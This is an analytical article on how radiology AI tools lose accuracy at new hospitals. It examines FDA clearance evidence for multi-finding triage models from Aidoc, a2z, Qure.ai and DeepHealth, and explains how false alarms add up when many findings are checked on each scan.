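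A broad system would have an advantage here. Suppose a trial randomly assigns 2,000 patients to have their scans read with or without a tool for one condition, which 1% of them have. Only about 20 patients, ten in each group, could benefit from an earlier diagnosis, which is far too few to show whether the tool prevents deaths. If the software covers eleven such conditions and no patient has two of them, about 220 patients could benefit. That is still a small number for a trial that measures deaths, but the trial would be much more likely to detect an effect. It would also test the system as a whole, which is useful to a hospital that plans to buy all of it.

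The result would be an average over the eleven conditions, so a benefit for patients with bowel obstruction could hide harm to patients with appendicitis. The trial could also test a bundle of eleven narrow tools if their makers shared the cost, but the result would apply only to hospitals that had bought the same eleven.

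## How accuracy changes at new hospitals

A clearance test or a trial measures a tool's accuracy at the hospitals that took part. At a new hospital, the tool is usually somewhat less accurate, and occasionally too inaccurate to use. The size of the drop depends on how the hospitals differ, and some differences are much easier to correct than others.

### What differs between hospitals

The most obvious difference is the scanner. A model works from the brightness of each point in an image, which depends on the machine, the radiation dose, the thickness of each CT slice, any contrast dye, and the software that turns the raw signal into a picture. A radiologist can read scans from two machines equally well even when the model scores them differently. If the new machine raises every score by a similar amount, sensitivity rises and specificity falls, but the AUC stays the same and the maker can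 correct for this by raising the threshold. If the new images lose the detail the model uses, patients with and without the disease get similar scores, so the AUC falls and no threshold will restore the lost accuracy.

Contrast dye seems to have the first effect on some models. In 2022 the RSNA ran a competition to detect neck fractures on CT, and researchers later tested the winning models on ordinary hospital scans. On scans without dye, the models had an average sensitivity of 67.0% and specificity of 92.9%. On scans with dye, sensitivity was 81.9% and specificity 72.1%, while the average AUC was nearly the same (89% and 88%). Doctors don't give dye at random, so the two groups of patients probably differed too, but we would expect this pattern if dye raises the models' scores.

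Patients also differ between hospitals, which changes both sensitivity and specificity. Older people have worn joints, old injuries and metal implants, which can hide a fracture or look like one. At hospitals where patients arrive later in their disease, tumours are larger and easier to find.

If a disease is more or less common at a new hospital but its cases are equally hard to spot, only the positive predictive value changes. In practice, frequency rarely changes alone. An emergency department that scans everyone after a minor fall will have fewer fractures per hundred scans. Those fractures may also be subtler, in which case sensitivity falls too.

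Testers can also label the scans differently, which changes the measured accuracy even if the software's output stays the same. Suppose a tool flags 90 of 100 recent fractures and 10 of 50 old, healed ones. Testers who count only recent fractures will report a sensitivity of 90%, while those who count both will report 67%.

Finally, a model may rely on cues that exist only where it was trained, like the hip-fracture model that had mostly learned which patients went to which X-ray machine. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that AI can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray, and that models relying on such demographic cues do worse in new settings. Without a cue it relied on, a model ranks patients less accurately, and a new threshold can't correct the ranking.

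| What differs | Sensitivity and specificity | Positive predictive value | Would a new threshold help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner or settings | Change, often in opposite directions | Changes | Often |
| Age, severity, other conditions | Change | Changes | Sometimes |
| How common the disease is | Stay the same if cases are equally hard | Changes | Only by trading missed cases for false alarms |
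| How testers label the scans | Measured values change | Measured value changes | No, the output is the same |
| Cues from the training hospital | Usually get worse | Usually gets worse | Rarely |

### How much accuracy models usually lose

For years, researchers had few external tests to combine. In 2019, AuntMinnie's *Most radiology AI studies lack proper validation* reported a South Korean team's finding that only 6% of recent radiology AI studies had used images from outside institutions.

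Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, gathered 83 studies that tested a total of 86 algorithms on outside data. Over 80% of the algorithms did worse on that data, and 24% did substantially worse, meaning their AUC fell by at least ten percentage points, according to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review of 535 articles published from 2015 to 2019, found 77 that allowed a direct comparison. Performance fell by 6% on average, with individual results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss.

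Another review, *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection*, found a pooled sensitivity of 89% for studies that tested models on data from the same source as the training data, and 83% for studies that used outside data. Specificity was about the same, at 83% and 85%. Since the two groups contained different studies, the gap in sensitivity may partly reflect differences between the models.

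More recent evidence, from only six studies, suggests that accuracy typically falls by less. Suleman and colleagues searched for papers published between January 2022 and June 2025 that tested a diagnostic model on CT or MRI scans, both from the hospitals where it was developed and from others. Across those that met their criteria, the median fall in AUC was about three percentage points.

They also concluded that specificity drops more than sensitivity, with falls of up to 24 points, but their data don't really support this. Four of the six studies reported both measures. Specificity rose in two, fell by one point in the third and by 24 points in the fourth, while sensitivity fell in three. The 24-point fall came from testing a neck-fracture model on older trauma patients, and only 50 of the scans showed no fracture. A specificity of 70% measured on 50 scans has a margin of error of about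 13 points.

These averages can mislead a hospital in two ways. First, an outside test can be easier than the original one. In *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, Pearson mentions an outside set of breast ultrasound images that Yu and colleagues found to contain very straightforward examples. Second, the reviews rely heavily on AUC, so a tool that ranks patients well at a new hospital but flags half of them would count as a success.

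### A neck-fracture tool at three hospitals

Several groups have tested Aidoc's neck-fracture tool, so its accuracy can be examined more closely. The triage tool checks CT scans for thin dark lines running through the neck bones.

Aidoc's clearance test in 2019 used 186 scans from three sites, two of them in the United States. According to Innolitics' *K190896 · Aidoc Medical, Ltd.* (2019), a copy of the public clearance record, the tool had a sensitivity of 91.7% and a specificity of 88.6%. Those percentages fit finding 66 of 72 fractures and correctly leaving 101 of 114 scans unflagged. The record also gives a positive predictive value of 47.2%, which fits the other figures only if about 10% of scans show a fracture.

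In a study published in 2021, Voter and colleagues tested the tool at the University of Wisconsin. It missed 55 of 122 fractures, a sensitivity of only 55%. The gap is too large to be due to chance, because the 95% intervals for the two tests are far apart.

The scanner model does not seem to explain it either. Sensitivity varied with the patient's age and the type of fracture, according to AuntMinnie's *Does radiology AI need more clinical validation?*. The tool disproportionately missed old fractures, fractures of the vertebral body (the main block of each bone), and fractures of the bony spurs that grow with age. Ordinary wear in the spine caused many of the false alarms. Both the patients and the labels therefore probably contributed. A hospital that wants the tool only for recent injuries might not mind if it misses a healed fracture, but that miss counts as an error in the Wisconsin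 figure.

In *CT Cervical Spine Fracture Detection Using a Convolutional Neural Network* (2021), Small, Osler and colleagues tested the tool on 665 scans from Lahey Hospital in Massachusetts and affiliated sites. It found 109 of 143 fractures, a sensitivity of 76%, with a specificity of 97%. The radiologists who originally read the scans, without the tool, found 93% of the fractures but missed seven that the tool caught. One of the tool's misses was a serious injury in which the bones had shifted far enough to press on the spinal cord. Small and colleagues explain that the tool can overlook such shifts because its makers designed it to detect lines in the bone.

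The Lahey test may have been harder or easier than ordinary practice. It included only patients who also had an MRI within 48 hours, often because their doctors were still worried after a normal CT or because the CT had shown an injury. The experts who decided which scans showed a fracture could see the tool's output as well as the MRI, which might have biased some close decisions in the tool's favour.

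The result also leaves out 162 scans that the tool couldn't process. Nearly all of them had been imported from other hospitals and lacked identifying data that the software could read. Thirty-five of the 162 scans showed fractures, and counting these as missed would lower the sensitivity to 61%. Small and colleagues expect far fewer such failures in live use, with the maker's technical support, but a hospital that receives many transferred patients should check whether the tool can process their scans.

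A University of Washington team had better results on 2,663 scans, according to an abstract from the American Roentgen Ray Society's annual meeting (ARRS (2024)). The tool found 90 of 108 acute fractures and had a specificity of 98.9%. Healed fractures did not count against the tool because the team was looking only for acute ones.

Aidoc obtained clearance for a newer version in October 2024 after testing it on 487 scans from six American sites. The FDA summary reports a sensitivity of 92.1% and a specificity of 92.6%.

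| Test | Fractures in test | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aidoc, 2019 clearance | 72 | 91.7% | 83% to 97% |
| University of Wisconsin | 122 | 55% | 46% to 64% |
| Lahey Hospital | 143 | 76% | 68% to 83% |
| University of Washington | 108 | 83% | 75% to 90% |
| Aidoc, 2024 clearance | 202 | 92.1% | 88% to 95% |

All three hospital teams measured a lower sensitivity than Aidoc did. Their results also differed by up to 28 points, so a fourth hospital could not have relied on any one of them. Some of the disagreement may come from software updates between tests, and some probably comes from the scans that Aidoc left out of its own tests. The 2024 summary shows that Aidoc's test of an earlier version excluded scans with motion blur or severe metal artefacts, and scans from machines with fewer than 64 detector rows. The 2024 test excluded only scans that didn't show enough of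 the neck, so its 92.1% is more relevant to ordinary practice.

### A mammography tool and a scanner update

In Scotland, researchers at the University of Aberdeen and the local health service, NHS Grampian, tested Mia, a mammography tool from the British company Kheiron, and the conditions it ran under changed during the test. Mia had a CE mark, and Kheiron had trained it on images from four manufacturers' machines, including those of Hologic, which made Grampian's machines. But nobody had evaluated Mia on the Hologic model that Grampian used.

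Mia gives each mammogram a score from 0 to 1, and Kheiron's preset threshold for recalling a woman for more tests was 0.1117. The researchers applied that threshold to 55,916 screening exams from April 2016 to March 2019. Mia's AUC was 95%, and it caught 438 of the 450 cancers that screening had found. It would also have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the screening service recalled. Fewer than 2% of Mia's recalls would have been for cancer.

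The researchers then gave Kheiron a sample of Grampian's exams, including 200 with confirmed cancer, and the company calculated a local threshold of 0.2938. With that setting, Mia's recall rate was steady for months and then jumped, on a different date for each of four machines. The image files showed that the cause was an upgrade of each machine's own software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia itself had not changed. Its monthly recall rate was 8% to 13% with the old machine software and 24% to 39% with the new. The recall rate of the first radiologists to read the exams did not jump.

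Kheiron responded by setting two thresholds, 0.2712 for images made before the upgrade and 0.4319 for those made after it. The results below come from 45,444 exams that the company had not used to set the original local threshold.

| | Cancers found, of 303 | Women recalled | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 298 | 21,929 | 48.3% |
| Mia, two local thresholds | 277 | 5,896 | 13.0% |
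| First human reader | 261 | 2,446 | 5.4% |

The new thresholds avoided about 16,000 recalls but caused 21 cancers to be missed, or roughly 760 recalls avoided for each cancer missed. Mia still recalled more than twice as many women as the human reader. It also found more cancers, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

A hospital could make this correction only if it had enough known cancers. Grampian's screening found about eight cancers per thousand exams, so 200 cancers represent roughly 25,000 exams, or about 16 months of screening. After the upgrade, the service had so few cancer cases from the new software that the researchers had to send Kheiron 35 more cases to make the second threshold reliable.

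Other screening services probably face similar changes. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, published in June 2026, examined most of the machines in the UK screening programme (498) and found a range of image-processing versions, settings and radiation doses. This shows that the conditions for a case like Grampian's are common, but the audit did not measure how these differences affect AI, so it cannot show how often such cases occur.

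### Tools that held up

Google's mammography AI did well in a larger test but had a similar problem with its threshold. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran it on exams of 115,973 women from five NHS screening services. Google Research led the work, so this was not an independent test. The AUC was 97.8% for cancers found at that screening. When the team also counted cancers that appeared over the next 39 months, a much harder standard, the AI found 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader found 43.7%. The AI's specificity was 94.3%, about one percentage point lower than the reader's. Performance remained good at all five services.

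Results were also similar across machines from Hologic, Siemens and GE. But within the Hologic group, the AI recalled 10.9% of women scanned on the newer Selenia Dimensions, which Grampian used, and 6.3% of those scanned on an older model.

The team then ran the AI silently at 12 screening sites in London, using thresholds based on images from about 2016. It recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After about two weeks, the team changed the thresholds, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The AUC for individual breasts was 98% in both the old data and the live run. Recall rates showed the problem within two weeks, when there were still too few cancers to measure sensitivity, as the whole live run included only 73.

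In two of the studies that Suleman and colleagues reviewed, the tools performed almost as well at new hospitals. A CE-marked tool for prostate cancer on MRI had a sensitivity of 96% in internal tests and 95% at new hospitals, and its specificity went from 68% to 67%. The accuracy of a model that classifies bone tumours on CT fell from 92.3% to 91.1%. Both projects used data from several centres, which Suleman and colleagues believe helped. Adding artificial examples to the training data can also help. Computer-generated lesions raised the AUC of a model for multiple sclerosis lesions on brain MRI from 83.6% to 93.3% on outside scans.

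Neck-fracture software has also had at least one good result. *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application*, published in January 2026, reports a sensitivity of 90.3% and a specificity of 91.9% on scans from five makers' machines. The test used 328 scans, the same number Innolitics gives for the clearance study of a product called CINA-CSpine. If the two are the same test, the paper adds detail to the clearance evidence but doesn't show how the software performs at any additional hospitals.

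An AI with good overall results can still perform worse for some patients. Health Imaging's *Age, race and density status influence AI performance on mammogram reads* describes a study in which all three characteristics affected the AI's results. Kelly and colleagues found no notable differences between their AI and the first reader by age, ethnicity, breast density or local deprivation, but they had little evidence for the smallest groups. Among 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, the AI's sensitivity was 4.8 points below the reader's, with an interval from 16 points below to no difference. At the study's overall cancer rate, that group would include only about 20 cancers.

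### Whether broad models lose less

Supporters of broad models can plausibly expect them to lose less accuracy at new hospitals, because a model trained on many kinds of image should rely less on the quirks of one scanner. Suleman and colleagues cite an experiment by Ozkan and Boix in which a model trained on a mix of scan types and views was up to 8% more accurate on unfamiliar tasks than models trained on one type.

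Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz (2026) report in *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* that, for electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), foundation models carry over to new datasets better than networks built for one task. They also warn of "catastrophic performance drops" at sites with different recording machines unless developers standardise the signals first. So broad training appears to help, but differences in equipment can still make a model much less accurate.

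A tool that covers few findings can still be trained on data from many hospitals. Suleman and colleagues cite a study of 610,000 chest X-rays in which models trained jointly across five institutions did better than models trained at one. But Small and colleagues report that Aidoc's neck-fracture tool found only 76% of fractures at Lahey, even though its training data included about 12,000 scans from 83 sites and covered every commercially available make of CT scanner.

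A Brazilian chest X-ray project tested one model with several outputs. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* (da Silva, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's accuracy on its developers' own data with its accuracy on an outside set of 1,092 X-rays. Atelectasis is a partly collapsed lung, and pneumothorax is air trapped around the lung.

| Finding | AUC, internal to external | Sensitivity, internal to external | Specificity, internal to external |
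|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 78% to 92% | 84% to 95% | 57% to 70% |
| Lung opacity | 78% to 91% | 89% to 90% | 50% to 72% |
| Atelectasis | 77% to 81% | 88% to 55% | 49% to 87% |
| Enlarged heart | 84% to 95% | 86% to 84% | 67% to 90% |
| Pneumothorax | 90% to 96% | 81% to 100% | 85% to 79% |
| Fluid around the lung | 90% to 95% | 92% to 80% | 70% to 92% |

The AUC rose for all six findings, probably because the outside X-rays were easier or had better labels, but the model missed 45% of the atelectasis cases, up from 12%. Sensitivity fell and specificity rose for atelectasis and fluid, as if the thresholds were now too high, while the opposite happened for pneumothorax. A hospital could not correct this model with a single adjustment, and could not have used a good result for pneumothorax to judge how well the model detected atelectasis. The developers have begun a trial in nine Brazilian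 cities, with the software locked throughout, and expect to publish results by January 2027.

Accuracy can also vary by body part. Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, gave mock exams to a commercial X-ray tool that covers seven findings. On the films it could read, its sensitivity was close to the radiologists' (83.6% versus 84.1%), but its specificity was lower (75.2% versus 87.3%). Most of its difficulties were with bones and joints, not chests. The examiners had chosen challenging films, so the test doesn't show how the tool would perform on ordinary hospital X-rays.

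None of this settles whether a broad model would lose less accuracy than a set of narrow tools. To settle it, researchers would have to run both on the same scans from hospitals that supplied training data to neither, with the thresholds fixed in advance. The head-to-head tests on abdominal CT are fairly close to this design, but familiarity with the data could account for much of the difference between the models. The average score for the brain model Neuro-VL combines scans from Michigan, where its developers trained it, with outside data, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy the model loses at other hospitals.

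Until researchers run that comparison, a hospital that changes scanners has little reason to test a broad model less thoroughly than narrow tools. It would need to check eleven thresholds either way. With a broad model, it could ask one maker to correct them all, but with a bundle of narrow tools it might have to persuade several companies, each of which would need examples from the new scanner of the finding its tool detects.

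## How one model was cleared for eleven findings

Aidoc's abdominal CT model has eleven thresholds of this kind, one for each urgent condition it detects. The company had to test all of them before the FDA cleared the model on 7 January 2026. The FDA (2026) published a summary of those tests with its clearance letter. The summary gives separate results for each condition, so it is a good guide to what the agency accepts as evidence for a broad product.

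### From one scan to eleven flags

When a hospital sends a CT scan to Aidoc's cloud server, the software checks that the scan is of a suitable type and analyses it for all eleven conditions. For each suspected condition, it raises a separate flag and picks an image slice to show the doctor as a preview. One flag is enough to mark a scan as urgent. The summary doesn't describe any ranking among the eleven, although a bowel that has lost its blood supply usually needs attention sooner than diverticulitis, an inflammation of small pouches in the colon.

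Aidoc calls the part that does this a "multi-triage module", fine-tuned from a locked foundation model. In a typical design like this, the foundation model turns the scan into a list of numbers describing its shapes and textures, and the module turns those numbers into a score for each finding. The software then compares each score with that finding's threshold. The summary doesn't show how much of the network the eleven findings share, so outsiders can't tell whether the module works more like one model or like eleven small ones attached to the same base.

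FDA documents can omit the foundation model behind a tool. In the summary for its aortic dissection tool, which the FDA published in 2025, Aidoc mentions only an AI algorithm and a database of images. The tool's foundation model appears in the public record only because Aidoc later compared the eleven-finding model with it. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* found the same omission for Aidoc's rib fracture tool, which the company announced as a product of its CARE1 foundation model but described in FDA documents only as "deep learning". A hospital could therefore buy several of Aidoc's narrow tools without learning from the FDA's documents that they share a foundation model, and perhaps its weaknesses.

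### Eleven tests on 1,769 scans

Aidoc ran the finished software on stored scans from six American sites. For each finding, it assembled 280 scans, about half of which showed the finding, and three senior radiologists decided the correct answers. The main target was an AUC above 95% for every finding. Sensitivity and specificity also had to exceed 80%.

| Finding | Scans with it | AUC | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
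|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverticulitis | 146 | 99.9% | 98.6% (95.1 to 99.8) | 98.5% (94.7 to 99.8) |
| Abscess | 139 | 99.2% | 95.0% (89.9 to 98.0) | 95.7% (91.0 to 98.4) |
| Appendicitis | 141 | 99.5% | 97.9% (93.9 to 99.6) | 97.8% (93.8 to 99.6) |
| Bowel ischaemia or gas in the bowel wall | 146 | 98.8% | 96.6% (92.2 to 98.9) | 96.3% (91.5 to 98.8) |
| Obstructing kidney stone | 150 | 98.6% | 94.0% (88.9 to 97.2) | 96.9% (92.3 to 99.2) |
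| Small bowel obstruction | 154 | 97.4% | 95.5% (90.9 to 98.2) | 96.0% (91.0 to 98.7) |
| Large bowel obstruction | 145 | 99.6% | 97.9% (94.1 to 99.6) | 99.3% (95.9 to 100) |
| Spleen injury | 140 | 100% | 99.3% (96.1 to 100) | 98.6% (94.9 to 99.8) |
| Liver injury | 140 | 99.9% | 98.6% (94.9 to 99.8) | 98.6% (94.9 to 99.8) |
| Kidney injury | 140 | 99.8% | 98.6% (94.9 to 99.8) | 99.3% (96.1 to 100) |
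| Pelvic fracture | 143 | 98.9% | 96.5% (92.0 to 98.9) | 96.4% (91.7 to 98.8) |

All eleven findings passed. The closest call was small bowel obstruction, where the interval for the AUC runs from 95.2% to 99.1%.

The 80% threshold for sensitivity and specificity is low. If a tool only just met it and the finding appeared in 1% of scans, about one in 26 of the tool's flags would be correct. The AUC threshold is stricter, because a model with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity would typically have an AUC of about 88%. Aidoc's results are far above the 80% threshold.

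The summary doesn't show whether Aidoc also tried the model on other conditions and dropped those that fell short. A maker can do that, since the clearance covers only the conditions it lists. But a perfect record on eleven findings is less impressive if the company picked them from a longer list after seeing the scores.

Aidoc also tested four alternative settings for each finding. For obstructing kidney stones, these range from a sensitivity of 96.0% with a specificity of 93.1% to a sensitivity of 88.0% with no false alarms among 130 scans. A hospital that could mix the five settings freely across eleven findings would have almost 49 million combinations. Aidoc's result for each finding would still apply, because changing the threshold for kidney stones doesn't affect the score for appendicitis. But the total number of alerts would vary a great deal, and Aidoc doesn't report it for any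 combination.

### How Aidoc saved 1,311 scans

Eleven separate sets of 280 would need 3,080 scans. Aidoc used 1,769, or 43% fewer, because some scans appear in more than one set.

Most of the reuse seems to involve scans without the finding. The eleven sets have 1,584 places for scans that show the finding and 1,496 for scans that don't. If a different scan filled each of the 1,584 places, only 185 scans would remain, and they could fill nearly all the other places if each appeared in about eight sets.

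Aidoc could instead have reused scans of one condition as negative cases for another, but the patients' sex suggests that it mostly didn't. Where sex is known, women account for 45% of the places for scans with a finding and 58% of those for scans without one. If the positive scans had also supplied most of the negatives, the two figures should be closer.

Suppose a maker tests *k* findings, each on *p* scans that show it and *n* that don't, and uses the same *n* scans every time:

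```
separate tests = k × (p + n)
shared tests   = k × p + n
```

With 140 positive scans for each finding and a shared set of 140 negative scans, eleven findings need 1,680 scans, close to Aidoc's total, instead of 3,080. The reduction can't exceed half, however many findings the maker adds, because each new finding still needs 140 scans of patients who have it. Those scans are hard to collect, especially for rare conditions.

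Reuse also links the eleven specificity figures, which may depend largely on the same couple of hundred scans. If those scans happened to be unusually clean, all eleven figures would be too high. Each sensitivity figure comes from about 140 patients with that condition, so a mistake in choosing the appendicitis cases wouldn't affect the figure for spleen injuries.

### A one-finding predicate

Aidoc's predicate, the aortic dissection tool, had a larger test for its one finding, with 509 scans from five sites, 205 of which showed a dissection. Its sensitivity was 92.7% (88.2% to 95.8%) and its specificity was 92.8% (89.2% to 95.4%). The newer model scored higher on both measures for every one of its eleven findings. That isn't evidence that breadth improves accuracy, because the diseases and scans were different.

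Aidoc argued that the two products were substantially equivalent because both do the same job and neither removes a scan from the ordinary queue or moves it down. The diseases differ, but each is urgent. On this view, a maker only has to show that its product triages accurately, which it can do for one finding or for eleven. Unlike the dissection tool, the new model also accepts scans taken without contrast dye, and Aidoc relied on its test results to address that difference.

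The argument works well for each finding separately but less well for all eleven together. The dissection tool alerts radiologists to one rare emergency. The newer model's alerts may concern the bowel, the kidneys or the pelvis, and there will probably be many more of them. When more scans move to the front of the queue, patients with unflagged scans wait longer, even if the software never moves a scan down. Aidoc's comparison of the two products covers users, image types and workflow, but not the number of alerts.

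In the summary for the dissection tool, Aidoc gives a positive predictive value of 24.7%, which implies that it assumed about 2.5% of scans would show a dissection, not the 40% in its test. Aidoc says it assessed positive predictive value for the eleven-finding model too, but that summary contains no figures. The conclusions of both summaries describe the products as tools for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, which neither of them detects. This text is probably left over from another submission. It doesn't change the results, but it suggests that nobody checked the published version very carefully.

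### Gaps in the published evidence

Aidoc gives no results for patients with more than one finding. A burst appendix often leaves an abscess, and the published figures don't include how often the model flags both. Eleven findings make 55 possible pairs. Some almost never occur, so testing every pair would be wasteful, but a maker could test the common ones. For triage alone, a missed second finding may not matter much, because one correct flag moves the scan up the queue. It would matter if a radiologist who saw the appendicitis flag then looked less carefully for the abscess.

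No doctors read scans with the software in this test, so it can't show whether they would use it or how much sooner they would open an urgent scan. Aidoc measured how long the software took to send an alert, which averaged 45 seconds, compared with 10.7 seconds for the dissection tool. Aidoc describes these times as similar, though the new model takes about four times as long. The extra half minute is unimportant if a scan would otherwise wait an hour. The time a patient saves depends on the length of the queue and how quickly someone responds to the alert.

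The negative scans included patients with cancer, inflammation, injuries and other conditions not on the list, which makes the test more realistic than one that used only healthy patients. But Aidoc also doesn't report how many patients had each condition or which conditions caused false alarms. A hospital that treats many people with chronic bowel disease might have more false alarms for diverticulitis than the table suggests.

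Results for separate patient groups are also missing. Federal rules for triage software, which Innolitics (2026) reproduces in its copy of the clearance record, require enough cases from important groups to measure accuracy in each. Aidoc lists the patients' ages and sexes, the makes of scanner and the thickness of the slices, but gives only overall accuracy. Separate results would still be imprecise for some groups. Only 36 women in the test had a kidney injury, so even if the model had caught them all, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity would extend down to about 90%.

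Aidoc doesn't say how many scans had contrast dye, which is a more serious omission because dye seemed to shift the scores of neck-fracture models so much. It does note that the criteria for including scans varied by finding. A hospital that looks for kidney stones on scans without dye can't tell from the summary how many such scans were in the test.

Some of this information may be in the product's labelling, which the same rules require to summarise results for relevant groups. A hospital should ask Aidoc for the labelling before buying.

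### Four more findings, and three other makers

Aidoc soon returned to the FDA with four more findings: collapsed lung, fluid around the heart, large aortic aneurysm, and shoulder fracture or dislocation. The FDA (2026) dated its letter 26 March, but *K253578 BriefCase-Triage* (2026), a commercial database page, gives the decision date as 26 February. Aidoc used the same predicate, and although the model had already passed eleven such tests, it still had to be tested on each new finding. Aidoc again used 280 scans per finding, but some scans were used for more than one finding, so the four tests took 772 distinct scans instead of 1,120.

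The predicate for a2z's seven-finding abdominal product was a tool for detecting bleeding in the head. Innolitics' *a2z-Unified-Triage* (2025), a copy of the public record, shows a different way of reusing scans. a2z collected one pool of 675 scans. Two radiologists checked each scan for all seven findings, and a third settled any disagreement.

| Product | Findings | Distinct scans | Sites | Scans with each finding | Sensitivity | Specificity |
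|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aidoc, aortic dissection | 1 | 509 | 5 | 205 | 92.7% | 92.8% |
| Aidoc, abdominal CT | 11 | 1,769 | 6 | 139 to 154 | 94.0% to 99.3% | 95.7% to 99.3% |
| Aidoc, later clearance | 4 | 772 | 6 | 134 to 138 | 94.8% to 97.8% | 95.9% to 99.3% |
| a2z, abdominal CT | 7 | 675 | 12 | 76 to 112 | 88.9% to 98.0% | 88.6% to 98.1% |

The a2z figures are for the product's balanced settings, except for swelling of the kidney, which has only a high-sensitivity setting.

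For diverticulitis, a2z had only 76 positive scans but 599 negative ones, so its interval for sensitivity is about eight percentage points wide and its interval for specificity about three. Aidoc's intervals for the same condition are both about five points wide. A2z's design is therefore more informative for a hospital worried about false alarms, and Aidoc's for one worried about missed cases.

Neither test can show which product is better. Both products detect small bowel obstruction, and a2z has a setting that matches the 96.0% specificity of Aidoc's default. At that specificity, Aidoc's sensitivity is 95.5% and a2z's is 91.9%, but the confidence intervals overlap and each company chose its own scans.

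The pass marks also differed within a2z's product. Five findings needed an AUC above 95%, while small bowel obstruction and free air (gas that has escaped into the abdomen, often from a hole in the bowel) needed only 80% sensitivity and specificity. The model passed on free air with 89.3% sensitivity and 88.6% specificity. If free air appeared in 1% of scans, about one in 14 of the scans flagged for it would actually have it.

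a2z goes further than Aidoc on combined findings and patient groups. It says it analysed scans with more than one finding and compared results by scanner, contrast dye and type of disease, without finding any clinically important drop. It gives no figures for these comparisons, and some groups must have been tiny, since Philips, Fuji and Hitachi scanners together supplied 22 of the 675 scans. The scans were also less varied than twelve sites would suggest, because a single New York site supplied a third of them.

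Two recent chest X-ray products group their findings into broader categories. Qure.ai's qXR-Detect draws boxes around suspicious areas and assigns each to one of six categories: lung, pleura (the lining around the lungs), bone, the central chest including the heart, hardware such as tubes and implants, or "other". Imaging Technology News (2026) reported its clearance in February. Because qXR-Detect is detection software, Qure.ai ran a reader study as well as a standalone test. Eighteen doctors read 301 X-rays with and without the software, at least 28 days apart. According to the summary the FDA published, their sensitivity rose from 89.0% to 93.4% and specificity from 55.6% to 62.2%. The doctors included emergency and family physicians, and the summary doesn't show whether radiologists benefited as much.

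This is better evidence of usefulness than either abdominal product has, but it concerns less specific claims. A radiologist quoted in the announcement counts more than 100 potential findings on a chest X-ray. A maker can cover many of these with six categories and report only six results. The lung category's AUC of 89.3% in the standalone test could combine excellent detection of pneumonia with poor detection of small nodules. Separate figures for each disease, like Aidoc's, would reveal such a difference.

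DeepHealth's September 2026 clearance also covers categories, four in this case. Two are quite specific, nodules and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), while the other two cover abnormalities of the central chest and of the space around the lungs. Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, describes the software as reportedly one of the first cleared chest X-ray products derived from a foundation model. According to Imaging Technology News, DeepHealth says the model should speed up development for further findings. A European version already analyses more than 2.8 million exams a year, though this figure doesn't measure its accuracy.

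### One system or a bundle with a shared base

The companies present these products as single systems. Pranav Rajpurkar of a2z told Imaging Technology News that the company had set out to build a "generalist system", and according to its clearance, the seven findings are meant to be used together as one device. That is accurate in practice, because a hospital installs one product from one company.

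The evidence looks more like that for a bundle of narrow tools. Aidoc reported a separate result for each of the eleven findings, and eleven narrow tools could have produced a table with the same columns. Aidoc reused scans across findings, but separate makers could have shared scans too. Innolitics' *Analysis of K252366 a2z-Unified-Triage* makes a similar point about a2z's product, describing a constrained "shell" of clear claims and bounded outputs that makes its performance easier to defend. The company has shown only that the model inside detects seven findings, whatever else it could detect.

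A hospital choosing between a bundle and a multi-finding model can therefore hold the model to the same standard as narrow tools, finding by finding, and reject it if the result for an important condition is too weak. But the model's clearance doesn't show how all its outputs perform together, which is also the main gap in the evidence for a bundle.

Aidoc could have filled much of that gap without collecting more scans. Its results use 3,080 answers about whether a scan shows a particular finding. If its radiologists had checked all 1,769 scans for all eleven findings, as a2z's radiologists did for seven, they would have given 19,459 answers, about six times as many. Aidoc could then have reported how often the model got all eleven answers right for a patient, and how it performed on patients with two conditions.

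## False alarms and shared failures when many findings are checked

The published tests of Aidoc's model cover one finding at a time, but a radiologist who uses it gets all eleven outputs at once. If a patient's abdominal CT scan shows none of the eleven conditions, each of the software's eleven checks could still produce a false alarm.

### Eleven checks on one healthy scan

If each check has a specificity of 98%, it leaves this scan unflagged 98% of the time. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so that a false alarm for appendicitis makes one for a kidney stone neither more nor less likely. All eleven checks then leave the scan unflagged 0.98¹¹ of the time, or 80%, and the other 20% of healthy scans get at least one false flag. For any number of checks, k:

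```
share of healthy scans flagged = 1 − (specificity 1 × specificity 2 × ... × specificity k)
```

"Healthy" here means free of the listed conditions. If every check had the 92.8% specificity of Aidoc's aortic dissection tool, the share would be 56%.

Errors may well be correlated, because a scan blurred by the patient's movement could set off several checks. The table shows how much this matters.

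| How the false alarms fall | Each check 98% specific | Each check 92.8% specific |
|---|---|---|
| All on the same scans | 2% of healthy scans flagged | 7.2% |
| Independently | 20% | 56% |
| Never two on the same scan | 22% | 79% |

The false-alarm arithmetic is the same for eleven separate tools and for one model with eleven outputs. It depends on how specific the checks are and how much their errors overlap. One model's errors might overlap more because its outputs share internal components, but a blurred scan can also cause errors in several separate tools. Overlap puts the false flags on fewer scans, which helps with triage because a single flag is enough to move a scan up the queue. The total number of false flags stays the same, averaging 22 per 100 healthy scans if each check has 98% specificity.

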